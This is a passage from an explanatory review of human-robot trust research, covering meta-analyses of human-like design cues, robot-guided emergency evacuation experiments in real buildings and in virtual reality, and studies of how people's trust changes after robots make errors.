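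Results also differed between settings. Human-like design had consistently positive effects in social robotics, where robots keep people company, teach them or help care for them. Its effects were less clear where people and robots worked together on a task, as in industry and services. According to Roesler, a human-like design can hide the fact that an industrial robot is a tool "and thus reduce the level of trust". The researchers had seen such negative effects in their own earlier experiments, which was one reason they did the meta-analysis.

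A robot's human-like shape may also make people feel less responsible for shared work. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Hinds and colleagues in which people felt less responsible for a task they shared with a human-like robot than for one they shared with a machine-like robot. This could weaken oversight even if people trusted both robots equally, because people who feel less responsible have less reason to check the work.

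In a widely cited 2011 meta-analysis, which they later revised, Peter Hancock and colleagues sorted the influences on trust in robots into those that concern the person, the robot and the environment. Stower and colleagues report that the robot's characteristics mattered most, and that the revision again identified the robot's attributes and performance as key. Xu and colleagues describe performance as the most important contributor to trust. In the puzzle-game experiments, too, people adopted advice mainly according to its quality.

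Performance can guide trust only if people can see it. Participants in the drone task never found out whether the robot was right, so they had to rely on first impressions and assumptions about machines. They might have trusted the robot much less if they had learned the correct answer after each trial. People also respond to aspects of performance other than accuracy. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) found that waiting time strongly affected trust and reliance, even with a robot in the room.

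### Which human-like cues matter most

Hancock's categories are too broad to show whether a human-like body affects trust more than a human-like voice. Xu and colleagues compared different cues in a meta-analysis of 44 studies with 4,147 participants in total. They counted virtual characters and voice assistants as social robots. For each study, they calculated a correlation between the cue and people's trust.

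| Cue | Example of a comparison | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Warm or neutral wording | 0.22 |
| Movement | Smooth or jerky motion | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| Face | With or without eye gaze | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Voice | Human or synthetic | 0.13 |
| Appearance | Human-like or machine-like shape | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| All cues together | | 0.14 to 0.17 |

Some studies reported only that a result was not significant, without giving a figure. Xu and colleagues therefore calculated each average twice, once counting those results as zero and once leaving them out. The ranges show both averages.

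Appearance had the smallest effect, with a correlation of 0.1, which means that a robot's appearance accounts for about 1% of the variation in people's trust. Even this may be too high, because when every study counted equally regardless of size, the average correlation fell to about 0.06 and the confidence interval included zero. The small effect surprised the researchers, who suggest that some human-like robots may have fallen into the uncanny valley, that people may expect machines to be objective, or that the novelty of human-like machines has worn off.

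The larger figure for language may partly reflect performance rather than style, because one of the studies in that group compared a robot that made errors with one that didn't. The meta-analysis also left out studies that measured trust only through behaviour, such as how much money people gave a robot, so its correlations reflect the trust people reported, not how often they relied on a robot. The search for studies ended in May 2020, before robots and avatars could hold open-ended conversations using today's language models.

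Human-like cues such as gestures and gaze had larger effects on trust in studies where the robot was in the room than in studies where it was on a screen (p = 0.013 with unreported results counted as zero). Xu and colleagues suggest that people may find a physically present robot more reliable and credible, but the analysis does not show that presence itself raised trust. Studies with physical robots may also differ from online studies in other ways, such as how long people spend with the robot.

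In the drone experiments, Holbrook and colleagues compared robot shapes only on a screen, where human-like cues may have less effect. A physical humanoid might influence people more than a physical machine with cameras, even though the animated versions had almost the same influence.

### Children and human-like robots

Most of this evidence concerns adults, and studies of children tentatively suggest the opposite. Stower and colleagues combined 20 studies in which children met a physical robot, usually NAO. They separated trust in a robot's competence from social trust, such as believing that it would keep a secret. Researchers measured trust in competence by, for example, asking children how helpful the robot was or observing whether they followed its instructions.

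The result for competence depended on the analysis. When the researchers analysed trust in competence alone, human-like features had a small positive effect that could be due to chance (d = 0.17, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41). When they analysed it together with social trust, the effect was negative (d = −0.26, 95% confidence interval −0.45 to −0.07). Because the effect changed direction between two reasonable analyses of the same studies, it is weak evidence that human-like features either raise or lower trust in competence.

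Part of the reversal may come from how Stower and colleagues classified the studies. They counted a robot that made errors as the more human-like one, because earlier research had found that robots seem more human when they make mistakes. In the separate analysis of competence, errors had a very large positive effect (d = 1.80), based on only three measurements. All the other types of comparison had negative estimates, though any of these could be due to chance. The positive average may therefore come mostly from the odd result for errors and provide little evidence about human-like bodies or behaviour.

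In the combined analysis, human-like behaviour significantly lowered trust in competence, but this estimate came from three measurements in a single study. Comparisons of different bodies showed no reliable effect. The studies were also far too small to detect such effects reliably. A typical experiment that compared separate groups had about 40 children, which gave it an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the average size. An 80% chance would have required 558 children in each group.

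Stower and colleagues offer two reasons why human-like features might lower children's trust in a robot's competence. Children may expect too much of a human-like robot and then be disappointed when it performs like a machine. They may also think a machine-like robot is cleverer because they associate machines with calculation and knowledge. Under the first explanation, trust in a human-like robot should start high and fall as the child uses it, while under the second, trust should be lower for human-like robots from the start. Almost all of the studies involved a single session, which makes it hard to tell which explanation is right.

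### Fit between form and task

People may trust a robot's competence more when its form seems to suit its task, which could explain why they trust human-like robots more in some studies than in others. A face and expressive gestures might make a robot seem better at comforting a patient, for example, but no better at sorting screws.

Holbrook and colleagues use this idea to explain why shape mattered so little in the drone task. Classifying images isn't a social activity, and a machine with cameras looks well suited to it. They predict that a humanoid would have a greater advantage in tasks such as negotiating or judging someone's intentions, where people might take its expressions and gestures as signs of social skill. Their experiments used only one task, so they couldn't test this prediction.

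The difference between social and industrial robots in the meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues is consistent with the idea that a humanoid shape helps more when it fits the task. But studies of companion robots and factory robots also differ in their participants, measures and robots, so the comparison doesn't test this idea directly. A better experiment would use humanoid and machine-like robots for the same social and technical tasks, with equally accurate advice, and measure how often people accepted right and wrong advice from each. If fit matters, the humanoid should have a larger advantage in the social task.

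Roesler and colleagues also found that human-like features help most when they serve a purpose in the task. TU Berlin gives the example of eye movements that show what a robot is processing. Unlike a permanent smile, these movements can warn a worker that the robot is about to pick up the wrong part, in time to stop it.

That benefit depends on the cue being connected to what the machine is doing. In the first drone experiment, the researchers programmed the humanoid to turn its head towards the photographs, but its opinions had nothing to do with them. The movement suited the task, and participants could reasonably have taken it as a sign that the robot was examining the same evidence as they were.

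## Following robots in emergencies

In the drone task, a wrong answer could hurt only the people in the photographs. Evacuation experiments make the participants feel threatened themselves, and measure reliance by where they go. Someone who follows a robot past an exit and towards a fire has relied on it, even if they later write on a questionnaire that they didn't trust it.

Wagner, Robinette and Howard point out in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2018) that an evacuee is in a different position from a supervisor. A supervisor can take over from a robot that goes wrong, but an evacuee can only choose between the robot's directions and their own judgement. These experiments therefore test whether people reject bad directions, not how well they monitor a machine over a long shift.

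### Smoke in the hallway

The best-known evacuation experiment is Robinette, Li and colleagues' *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and didn't tell them that there would be an emergency. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a press release, describes what happened to each person:

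1. A brightly coloured robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led the participant to a conference room. A hidden researcher was steering it.
2. The participant closed the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article.
3. The researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm.
4. The participant opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, which now had red lights on and was pointing with white arms.
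5. The robot directed the participant to an exit at the back of the building. The participant could go there or leave by the doorway they had come in through, which had exit signs.

The main study had 26 participants. For half of them, the robot went straight to the conference room. For the other half, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. Robinette's team expected people who had seen these mistakes to ignore the robot in the emergency, but all 26 followed it.

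Each group had only 13 people, so the result is imprecise. If all 13 follow a robot that has just got lost, the true share of people who would follow it could still be as low as 75% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). But even 75% would be high for a guide that had failed a few minutes earlier.

The experiment had no group without a robot, so it can't show directly how much the robot changed people's routes. It probably changed them a lot, since most participants would probably have gone back the way they came if the robot had not been there. The press release cites research showing that people in real evacuations sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for a more familiar entrance.

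Following the robot may not have been a mistake. The robot pointed to a real exit, and the familiar way out led through a hallway full of smoke. Participants might reasonably have thought that an emergency robot would direct them to a safer route. The evidence of overtrust in the main study is that the robot's earlier mistakes made no difference to whether people followed it, not that following it put anyone in danger.

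### Broken robots and a dark room

Robinette and colleagues then tested the remaining 16 volunteers with worse robots. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, list five people with an immobilised robot and six with a robot that gave wrong directions during the emergency, which leaves five with a "broken" robot. According to the press release, several participants saw the robot stop moving and heard an experimenter say it had broken down.

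The robot pointed the six people in this group to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way in. Even so, most of them did not leave by the safe route they already knew, and some followed the robot's directions.

Wagner and colleagues give combined figures for all 42 volunteers. All 13 people whose robot had made no mistakes followed it, and 27 of the other 29 "followed or stood by" it. All 13 people in the main study who saw the robot get lost followed it, so 14 of the 16 in the small groups must have followed it or stood by it. Standing beside a robot is different from following its directions into a dark room, but a person who stood there in a real fire would still not be getting out.

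According to the press release, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. The two people who neither followed nor stood by it were therefore probably in the dark-room group. If so, four of the six in that group followed or stood by the robot, which is compatible with a true share of about 22% to 96%. The dark-room result shows that some people will follow absurd directions, but six people are too few to estimate how common this is.

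### A machine with pointer arms

The robot was a machine with lights, a label and arms for pointing, not a humanoid. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2016) had tested with 192 participants how a robot could direct people in a building too noisy for speech, and the arms came from that work. Wagner's slides on a larger set of tests, with 368 people, report that people couldn't work out where to go from a robot's movement alone. A changing sign worked well at close range, and directions given with several arms were easy to understand.

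The arms therefore served much the same purpose as an arrow on a road sign. But pointing is also a human gesture, so the robot had at least one human-like cue. Because everyone saw the same robot, the experiment can't show whether its arms, or anything else about its appearance, made people more willing to follow it. Everyone in the main study followed the robot, so a humanoid could not have produced a higher rate.

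The experiment does show that a robot doesn't need a human-like body to lead people away from a known exit. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), a later study with physical robots, supports this. Researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning and had a robot offer to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. They tested 112 people, alone or in groups, with two approaches to designing the robot, and about 95% followed it.

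### Why the earlier mistakes made no difference

The result of the smoke experiment surprised the researchers partly because people had behaved differently on a screen. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them through virtual mazes. Wagner and colleagues report that when the maze was an emergency, with 30 seconds to get out alive, a single failure by the robot halved how often people chose to follow it in the next maze. When only a cash bonus for speed was at stake, the drop was 30%.

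The researchers also built a virtual office where the robot led people to a meeting room before an emergency, much as in the real building. Again, far fewer people followed the robot if it had taken a roundabout route to the meeting.

Fear is one possible reason for the difference. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that feeling in real danger may increase overtrust, and that people may be shifting responsibility to the robot. Wagner and colleagues cite evidence that people become passive in emergencies and accept most instructions. They add that stress may make people focus on the most obvious way out, which was the one the robot pointed to.

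However, many participants don't seem to have been very frightened. They gave the emergency low scores for realism, according to Wagner's slides. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger.

A simpler explanation is that people didn't realise they had a choice. The virtual mazes began with a question about whether participants wanted the robot's help, which reminded them that they could refuse. In the real hallway, people focused mostly on the robot, and few noticed the exit sign. Wagner and colleagues accept that this may not count as trust under their definition, because a person who sees only one option has not weighed up whether the robot is competent. This explanation fits the low realism scores better than fear does, although both could be partly right.

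Participants' own accounts don't establish whether they trusted the robot. When asked, 81% indicated that following it meant that they did, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that they inferred this from what they had just done. Most had noticed the robot's earlier mistake, so they had evidence that it was unreliable.

### Fires and shootings in virtual reality

Researchers needed a more controlled emergency to test whether people would follow a robot when they knew about other exits. Such emergencies are difficult and expensive to stage in real buildings, as Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues explain in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022). Holbrook's laboratory at the University of California, Merced, therefore used virtual reality (VR), in which participants wear a headset and can look and walk around a simulated building.

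Holbrook and colleagues described an early version of the experiment in 2023. It simulated a shooting at a university:

1. The participant met a physical robot in the laboratory, either the humanoid RoboThespian or a less human-like machine. The robot explained that the study was collecting opinions on possible new campus buildings.
2. The participant put on the headset and saw a copy of the laboratory, with the robot in the same place. They sat in a swivel chair and walked by sliding their feet.
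3. In the first virtual building, the robot gave a short tour and then encouraged the participant to explore freely for two minutes while it followed. Afterwards, it asked the participant to lead the way out through any exit they liked.
4. In the second building, the robot made two obvious navigation errors.
5. Gunfire and screams broke out. The participant saw someone die and a window shatter. A large whiteboard offered a good place to hide, and other people were escaping through nearby exits.
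6. The robot asked the participant to follow it and gave a series of bad directions. The last was towards a distant exit near the attacker.

In a comparison group, the robot announced the emergency, said it would power down and then stopped responding. This showed what people did without a robot to guide them.

The laboratory published a larger study in *Computers in Human Behavior* in late 2026. Its design was similar, according to a Korean news report by 홍 (Hong, 2026), *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*. About 300 students experienced either a simulated fire or a simulated shooting. The researchers copied their real laboratory down to a red stapler on a desk. During the fire, a device around the participant's neck released the smell of smoke, and a heater blew warm air. During the shooting, participants heard recordings of screams and breaking glass.

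As in the earlier version, the robot first took two wrong turns and admitted its mistakes. When the emergency began, it told participants to follow it.

| Robot | Participants who passed safe exits or hiding places and went towards the danger |
|---|---|
| Humanoid | 69% |
| Non-humanoid | 49% |
| Both robots combined | 59% |
| Switched off | None (everyone fled or hid) |

Hong gives no group sizes, but the combined figure of 59% is exactly halfway between the two robots' figures. The groups must therefore have been about the same size, and the 59% can't include people whose robot had switched off. If each robot had about 100 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be roughly 7 to 33 percentage points. With 150 each, it would be about 9 to 31. The humanoid's advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be much smaller or larger than 20 points.

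This experiment is the clearest evidence so far that a human-like body can make people act on bad advice. 69% of participants followed the humanoid, compared with 49% who followed the machine. Because so many people followed the machine too, replacing the humanoid with it would have prevented only about three in ten of the cases in which someone followed the humanoid into danger.

The robot led everyone towards danger, so the experiment measured how often people followed bad directions (the false-alarm rate, F, in signal detection theory) but not how often they would follow good ones (the hit rate, H). It therefore can't show whether the humanoid made people worse at telling good directions from bad. A humanoid might also persuade more people to follow good directions, which could save lives in a real fire. Separating these effects would require a robot that led some participants to safety.

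People can also rely on a robot by staying where they are, so counting only those who walk towards a fire would miss this kind of reliance. UC Merced's *How I AI*, an article about Holbrook's laboratory, describes a study in which more than half of participants delayed leaving because the robot told them to stay. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* warns that people may wait for an evacuation robot to appear before they start to leave.

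### Liking the robot and believing in its ability

It isn't clear that people followed the humanoid because they thought it was more competent. Hong reports that participants who liked the robot were more likely to follow it into danger. The researchers suggest that extreme stress narrows people's attention and makes them want to stay close to others, and that this becomes dangerous when they treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion.

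On this account, a frightened student might stay with the humanoid because she doesn't want to be alone, even if she has noticed that it keeps getting lost. That would be a safety problem, but she would not be wrong about the robot's ability. Alternatively, liking the robot could have made participants think it was better at finding the way out, which would be a halo effect. In the 2023 version, participants rated how likeable, intelligent and alive the robot seemed both before and after it made its mistakes. Comparing how well the likeability and intelligence ratings predict who followed the robot would help to distinguish these explanations.

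Participants may also have felt less responsible for their own safety. Holbrook, quoted in the UC Merced article, describes people who feel that responsibility has passed to the robot because it is "in charge". People can hand responsibility to a guide without thinking the guide is especially competent, as tourists often do on a group tour.

### Doing what the experimenter wants

A common objection to these experiments is that people were obeying the researchers. In the smoke experiment, before the emergency began, the researchers had asked volunteers to follow the robot. A commenter on Schneier's blog post about the study, *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), suggested that the robot might have stood in for whoever gave that instruction. The researchers thought it might have become an "authority figure".

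The condition in which an experimenter said that the robot had broken down partly answers this objection, because people who wanted to please the experimenter had no obvious reason to keep following the robot after that. But very few people were in this condition.

The free-exploration phase in the VR experiment better addresses the concern that participants followed the robot because they thought the simulation required it. Holbrook and colleagues included the phase to prevent that assumption. Participants practised wandering off, chose an exit for themselves and heard from the robot that they could leave through any exit they saw. This probably didn't remove all the pressure to follow, since the permission to explore came from the researchers' robot.

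The switched-off condition doesn't rule out the possibility that participants were only obeying the robot, because a robot that has powered down gives no instructions. Obedient participants would follow the robot when it asked them to and run for an exit when it didn't, which is what the researchers found.

The difference between the two robots is more informative than how many people followed either one. Obedience to the experimenter could explain part of the 49% who followed the other robot, but it can't easily explain why the figure was 20 percentage points higher for the humanoid, because participants had the same reasons to obey whichever robot they met.

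Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that people defer to robots without an experimenter watching. Wagner and colleagues describe a study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot outside a locked student dormitory asked passers-by to let it in. The students did not know they were in an experiment. Groups let the robot in about 70% of the time, and individuals did so about 80% of the time when it posed as a food-delivery robot. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. But people may have been polite or curious, and holding a door open is weak evidence that they thought the robot was competent.

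### Knowing that the danger is staged

Participants also know that a university won't deliberately expose them to a real fire. They may follow a robot towards simulated flames out of curiosity, or because they think the scenario is meant to continue that way. In the 2023 version of the VR study, research assistants warned participants that the simulation might include life-threatening emergencies, so the gunfire wasn't a complete surprise.

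The switched-off condition is the best answer to this objection. Everyone in it fled or hid, which shows that people recognised the danger, knew how to reach safety and were willing to do so. If they had treated the emergency as a joke, some would probably have gone to look at the fire. But people may still have been playing a part. A participant might think that a sensible person would flee when alone, and that players are meant to follow the robot when there is one.

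Free exploration helps less here. It may have made the emergency more convincing by giving people time to get used to the virtual building, but it also let them find out that nothing in the simulation could hurt them.

There is some evidence that people behave similarly in virtual and physical emergencies. In a pre-registered study (one whose plan is recorded in advance), *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical fire-alarm experiment in VR. The two versions closely matched in which exit people chose, how long they took to leave and how much they trusted the robot. This shows that VR can replace a staged alarm in a real building, but not that people would behave the same way in a real fire, since the physical version was also an experiment.

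People may also trust a robot in VR for different reasons than in real life. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) compared teamwork with robots in virtual and real settings. In the real setting, participants linked their trust to the robots' physical presence. One noticed an error but still mostly trusted the robots because "they're in the room, physically". In the virtual setting, participants based their trust on results. If the same is true in emergencies, people who have just watched a robot get lost might be more sceptical of it in VR than in a real building.

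Staging the emergency could make the figures too high or too low, and it is hard to say which. People who know they are safe could be more willing to take a risk with a bad guide, but real fear could make people more passive and so more likely to follow. Either effect could be large, so the 59% figure does not predict what would happen in a burning building.

### Students and labels

Almost all of these participants were students, and neither the free-exploration phase nor the switched-off condition addresses this limitation. Students may be more used than other people to following instructions in university research, and these students had no responsibility for anyone else in the building. A nurse who had to evacuate a ward might look harder for another exit. The participants in the virtual office experiment had an average age of about 32, and many of them stopped following a robot that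 had got lost. But that experiment also took place on a screen, unlike the smoke experiment, so comparing the two can't show whether age or occupation matters.

The robot's label is a more specific problem for the smoke experiment. Another reader of Schneier's post pointed out that taking someone to a meeting is not the main job of an "Emergency Guide Robot", so getting lost on the way might be weak evidence of how well it handles a fire. The reader proposed a fairer test, in which the robot would mislead people in one emergency and then guide them in another.

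The virtual mazes came close to that test. When the robot failed in the first emergency, half as many people followed it in the second. But people also followed the robot less in the virtual office, where it made its mistake on the way to a meeting. They evidently counted a mistake in one job against the robot in another, so the label probably isn't the whole explanation for what happened in the smoke.

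The 2023 version of the VR experiment avoids most of this problem through its cover story. The robot introduced itself as a guide to campus buildings, and it made its errors while guiding people around one. No label suggested to participants that it had special knowledge of fires or shootings. The robot could also explain its directions in a real evacuation, but Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues found in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020) that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot when a crowd was going another way.

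### Why shape mattered more than in the drone task

A humanoid body had a much larger effect in the VR emergencies than in the drone task, where the talking humanoid led people to reverse their answers only about three percentage points more often than the machine with the text box did.

The humanoids had almost the same success in both settings, at 68% in the drone task and 69% in the VR emergencies. The main difference is that the machine-like robots had much less influence in the emergencies than in the drone task. Changing an answer and walking towards gunfire are different acts, so the similar figures for the humanoids may be a coincidence. Still, they suggest that a good explanation should cover why people were less willing to follow a machine-like robot, as well as why they were willing to follow a humanoid.

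Holbrook and colleagues explained the weak effect of shape in the drone task by the fit between a machine's form and its task, and this fit could also account for the result here. A machine with cameras may look suited to classifying images but not to leading a frightened person out of a building, which is probably a more social task.

The type of threat could also matter, since people in the drone task worried about harming others, while people in the VR emergencies were in simulated danger themselves. If danger makes people want company, they may prefer a humanoid to a robot that looks less human. The link between liking the robot and following it fits this explanation, but it would also fit a halo effect.

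The experiments also differed in how much people could see for themselves. In the drone task, they had only a brief memory of a symbol, so a confident second opinion from any source was valuable. In the VR emergencies, they could see exits and flames. That may explain why fewer people obeyed the machine, but it makes the humanoid's success more surprising. In Kulms and Kopp's puzzle game, people who could see that advice was bad rejected it whether or not it came from a human-like figure. The emergency seems to have stopped many people from using what they could see, perhaps because of fear or lack of time.

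The experiments also differed in how people met the robots. Participants in the second drone experiment saw them on their own computer screens. In the 2023 version of the VR experiment, participants met a physical robot before entering the simulation, and in the simulation the robot stood and moved beside them. Xu and colleagues' meta-analysis found that human-like cues such as gaze and gesture had larger effects on trust when the robot was in the room. A robot in VR may be closer to this than a robot on a computer screen.

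The robots in the evacuation experiments may also have differed in ways unrelated to being human-like. Holbrook's laboratory has used the humanoid Ameca as well as machines shaped like dogs and tanks. A tall humanoid is easier to see through smoke than a low machine on wheels, and may be easier to walk behind. Some of the 20 points could come from height or visibility. An experiment with only two robots can't separate these features, so a tall robot without a face or arms would be a useful comparison.

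Finally, chance may have exaggerated the contrast. The difference in the drone task was three points, and a simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 7 points. The true interval is wider because each person faced several disagreements, and it could overlap with the lower end of the interval for the VR emergencies. The effect of shape is probably larger in an emergency, but the data don't show that it is six or seven times as large.

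An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by using the same two robots in VR for three tasks: classifying photographs, finding a room in a calm building and escaping from a fire. If immersion matters, the humanoid should have a similar advantage in all three. If fit matters, it should have an advantage in both guiding tasks. If people follow the humanoid mainly because they are afraid, it should have an advantage only in the fire.

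## What happens to trust when a human-like system makes mistakes

The robots in the evacuation experiments got lost before the emergency began, but many people still followed them during it. In the virtual-reality study, after these wrong turns, more people followed the humanoid than the other robot. They may have forgiven the humanoid more easily, or they may have been more willing to follow it from the start.

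Researchers have made opposite predictions about how people react when a human-like system makes a mistake. Some predict that people will be more forgiving, because they expect humans to make mistakes, whereas someone who expects a plain computer to be nearly perfect may lose faith in it after a single error. Others predict that people will judge a human-like system more harshly, because it led them to expect more. A robot that nods while someone is talking seems to understand, so a nonsensical reply from it is more disappointing than the same reply from a plain computer. One explanation, from an article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, is that when an AI system seems to make its own choices, people rely less on their trust in its designer and feel more betrayed by the system if it fails.

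Forgiving a system's mistakes and being disappointed by them could both weaken oversight. A forgiving supervisor may be slow to notice that a system has become unreliable, and a disappointed one may stop using a system that is usually right.

### Trust resilience

The best-known evidence for forgiveness comes from *Almost Human*, a 2016 paper by Ewart de Visser and colleagues. In three experiments, people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, an effect de Visser and colleagues call "trust resilience". The effect was larger when uncertainty was greater, which fits the idea that appearance matters most when people have little else to judge by.

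The advice in these experiments was getting worse, so people who kept more of their trust may have been slower to adjust. This resilience was useful only if people advised by the plain computer lost more trust than its errors justified.

A later experiment found little sign of the effect. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, had 60 people guess the meanings of 96 foreign words. After each guess, participants received a recommendation, rated their trust in it and gave a final answer. The recommendations came from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and their reliability fell in steps from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently for different agents, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. Each participant used all four agents, so someone who had seen one become less reliable may have expected the same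 from the next.

Expressive behaviour may also make people more forgiving. *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (Robohub, 2016), a researcher's account of their experiment with the humanoid assistant BERT2, reports that people may trust an expressive robot more even if it makes mistakes. Some may lie to it to avoid hurting its feelings. A supervisor who felt the same way might hesitate to mark its work as wrong.

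### Obeying and liking a faulty robot

Two other well-known experiments seem to show people forgiving robots, but neither compared a human-like machine with a plainer one.

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, had 40 people visit a house where they expected to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot received them. For some participants the robot worked properly, while for others it carried out the wrong command and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. The robot then made four odd requests: to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with the friend's password.

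People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy than the working one but were about as willing to do what it asked. Their willingness depended more on whether they could undo the action than on whether the robot was faulty. The experiment had only 40 people in two groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in compliance.

The same researchers analysed participants' explanations in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015). Of the 40 people, 26 gave reasons that the researchers classed as "autopilot mode". One of them "thought it was odd but did not question the decision". Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, and six expressed regret. People who saw the robot's faults did trust it less, so these answers suggest that a supervisor can lose trust in a machine and still do as it asks.

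In Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues' *To Err is Robot* (2017), 45 people answered questions from a NAO robot and then followed its instructions for building with LEGO. For 21 of them, the robot made eight mistakes, including interrupting the person, repeating a sentence six times and failing to grasp an object.

| Average rating (1–5) | Robot with errors | Robot without errors | p |
|---|---|---|---|
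| Likeability | 4.30 | 3.93 | 0.044 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.33 | 3.23 | 0.72 |
| Anthropomorphism | 1.97 | 2.33 | 0.11 |

In a study by Mirnig and colleagues, people liked a robot more when it made mistakes. The researchers had predicted this from the pratfall effect, in which a blunder makes an impressive person more attractive by making them seem more human. But people rated the blundering robot as slightly less human-like, if anything, which doesn't support that explanation. The likeability result is also only just statistically significant, and it was one of three ratings tested, which makes a chance finding more likely.

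The experiment didn't measure trust, and the robot's mistakes were harmless and had little to do with its knowledge. Mirnig and colleagues describe another experiment, by Ragni and colleagues, in which a robot made errors while competing against people in reasoning and memory tasks. People enjoyed the contest more when the robot made errors, but they rated it less competent, reliable and intelligent.

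### An expressive robot that interrupted people

The main evidence that people punish human-like systems more for mistakes comes from a study of Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, had 50 men talk and make decisions with the robot in person. De Visser, who led the research on trust resilience, also worked on this study. A Drexel University press release, *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, describes the method.

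Half the men met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. The other half met a Pepper that spoke the same lines but stayed still. A hidden person controlled both versions. Each man had three interactions with the robot, and each interaction had three parts:

1. They chatted for four minutes about a topic such as travel or music.
2. The man imagined being stranded on an island and chose the most useful of three items. The robot argued for one he hadn't chosen.
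3. He ranked five paintings, heard the robot's critique and could change his ranking.

The robot behaved well in the first two interactions. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked the man to repeat himself and defended its choices with illogical arguments.

The researchers measured the men's reactions in four ways:

- **Brain activity.** A sensor on the forehead tracked oxygen levels in the front of the brain. The researchers focused on one region that responds when something breaks expectations and another that helps people work out what others intend.
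- **Oxytocin.** Saliva samples, taken three times, showed levels of this hormone, which researchers associate with social bonding.
- **Reported trust.** The men answered questions about trust and rapport after each interaction.
- **Influence.** Researchers used video recordings to count how often the men changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion.

When the robot began to make errors, reported trust dropped sharply for both versions, and the robot's influence on decisions fell by more than half. With the expressive robot, activity in the two brain regions also rose and became more closely coordinated. In exploratory analyses, men with more closely coordinated activity had higher oxytocin, those with higher oxytocin trusted the robot less, and those who trusted it less took less of its advice. This chain appeared only with the expressive robot. The researchers think that oxytocin reflected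 wariness instead of affection, and that the men reacted to the expressive robot's errors as they would to rudeness from a person.

The robot's loss of influence was partly justified, because its arguments had become illogical. It doesn't show that the men had become too suspicious.

### Conflicting accounts of the Pepper study

Published accounts disagree about whether the expressive robot lost more trust. *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, a George Mason University press release, says that trust declined "faster and more dramatically" with the expressive version. *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) says, despite its headline, that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive.

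The paper's abstract supports the more cautious account. Topoglu and colleagues report there that errors reduced trust and influence, and that expressiveness "amplified these effects". But the evidence they give for this is stronger brain activity and closer links between brain activity, oxytocin and trust. They don't report a larger average fall in trust. In his doctoral thesis, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior* (2026), Topoglu likewise attributes the loss of trust and influence to errors, and the extra brain activity to the animated robot.

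Oxytocin can be more closely linked to the loss of trust with one robot than with another, even if the average loss is the same. Suppose trust drops by an average of two points with each robot. With the expressive robot, the men with the most oxytocin might lose three points and those with the least might lose one, while with the motionless robot, oxytocin might make no difference. The expressive robot would then have changed only which men lost the most trust.

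The study also can't show that trust fell faster. The men rated their trust after each interaction, and errors occurred only in the third, so only one rating came after the errors. Because the errors always came last, tiredness or boredom might also explain some of the decline. Further analyses in which the order varied gave slight support for the pattern involving oxytocin.

Both versions of the robot were humanoid, so the study tests the effect of expressive behaviour and can't show whether a humanoid loses more trust than a robot that doesn't look human. All the participants were young men. The safest conclusion is that both versions lost trust and influence when they made errors, and that expressiveness may have made the men treat the errors as social offences.

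Politeness doesn't seem to make up for a robot's mistakes either. Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors*, tested a mobile robot and a robot arm, neither humanoid, with 59 young adults who had engineering backgrounds. Participants preferred a strict robot that made no errors to a polite one that made errors. They may have cared more about performance than other users would, but Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study of older adults in which friendliness also failed to make up for errors.

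### When losing trust is the right response

A fall in trust can correct overtrust, but it goes too far if people then reject a system that would still help them. Human-factors researchers call this rejection "disuse."

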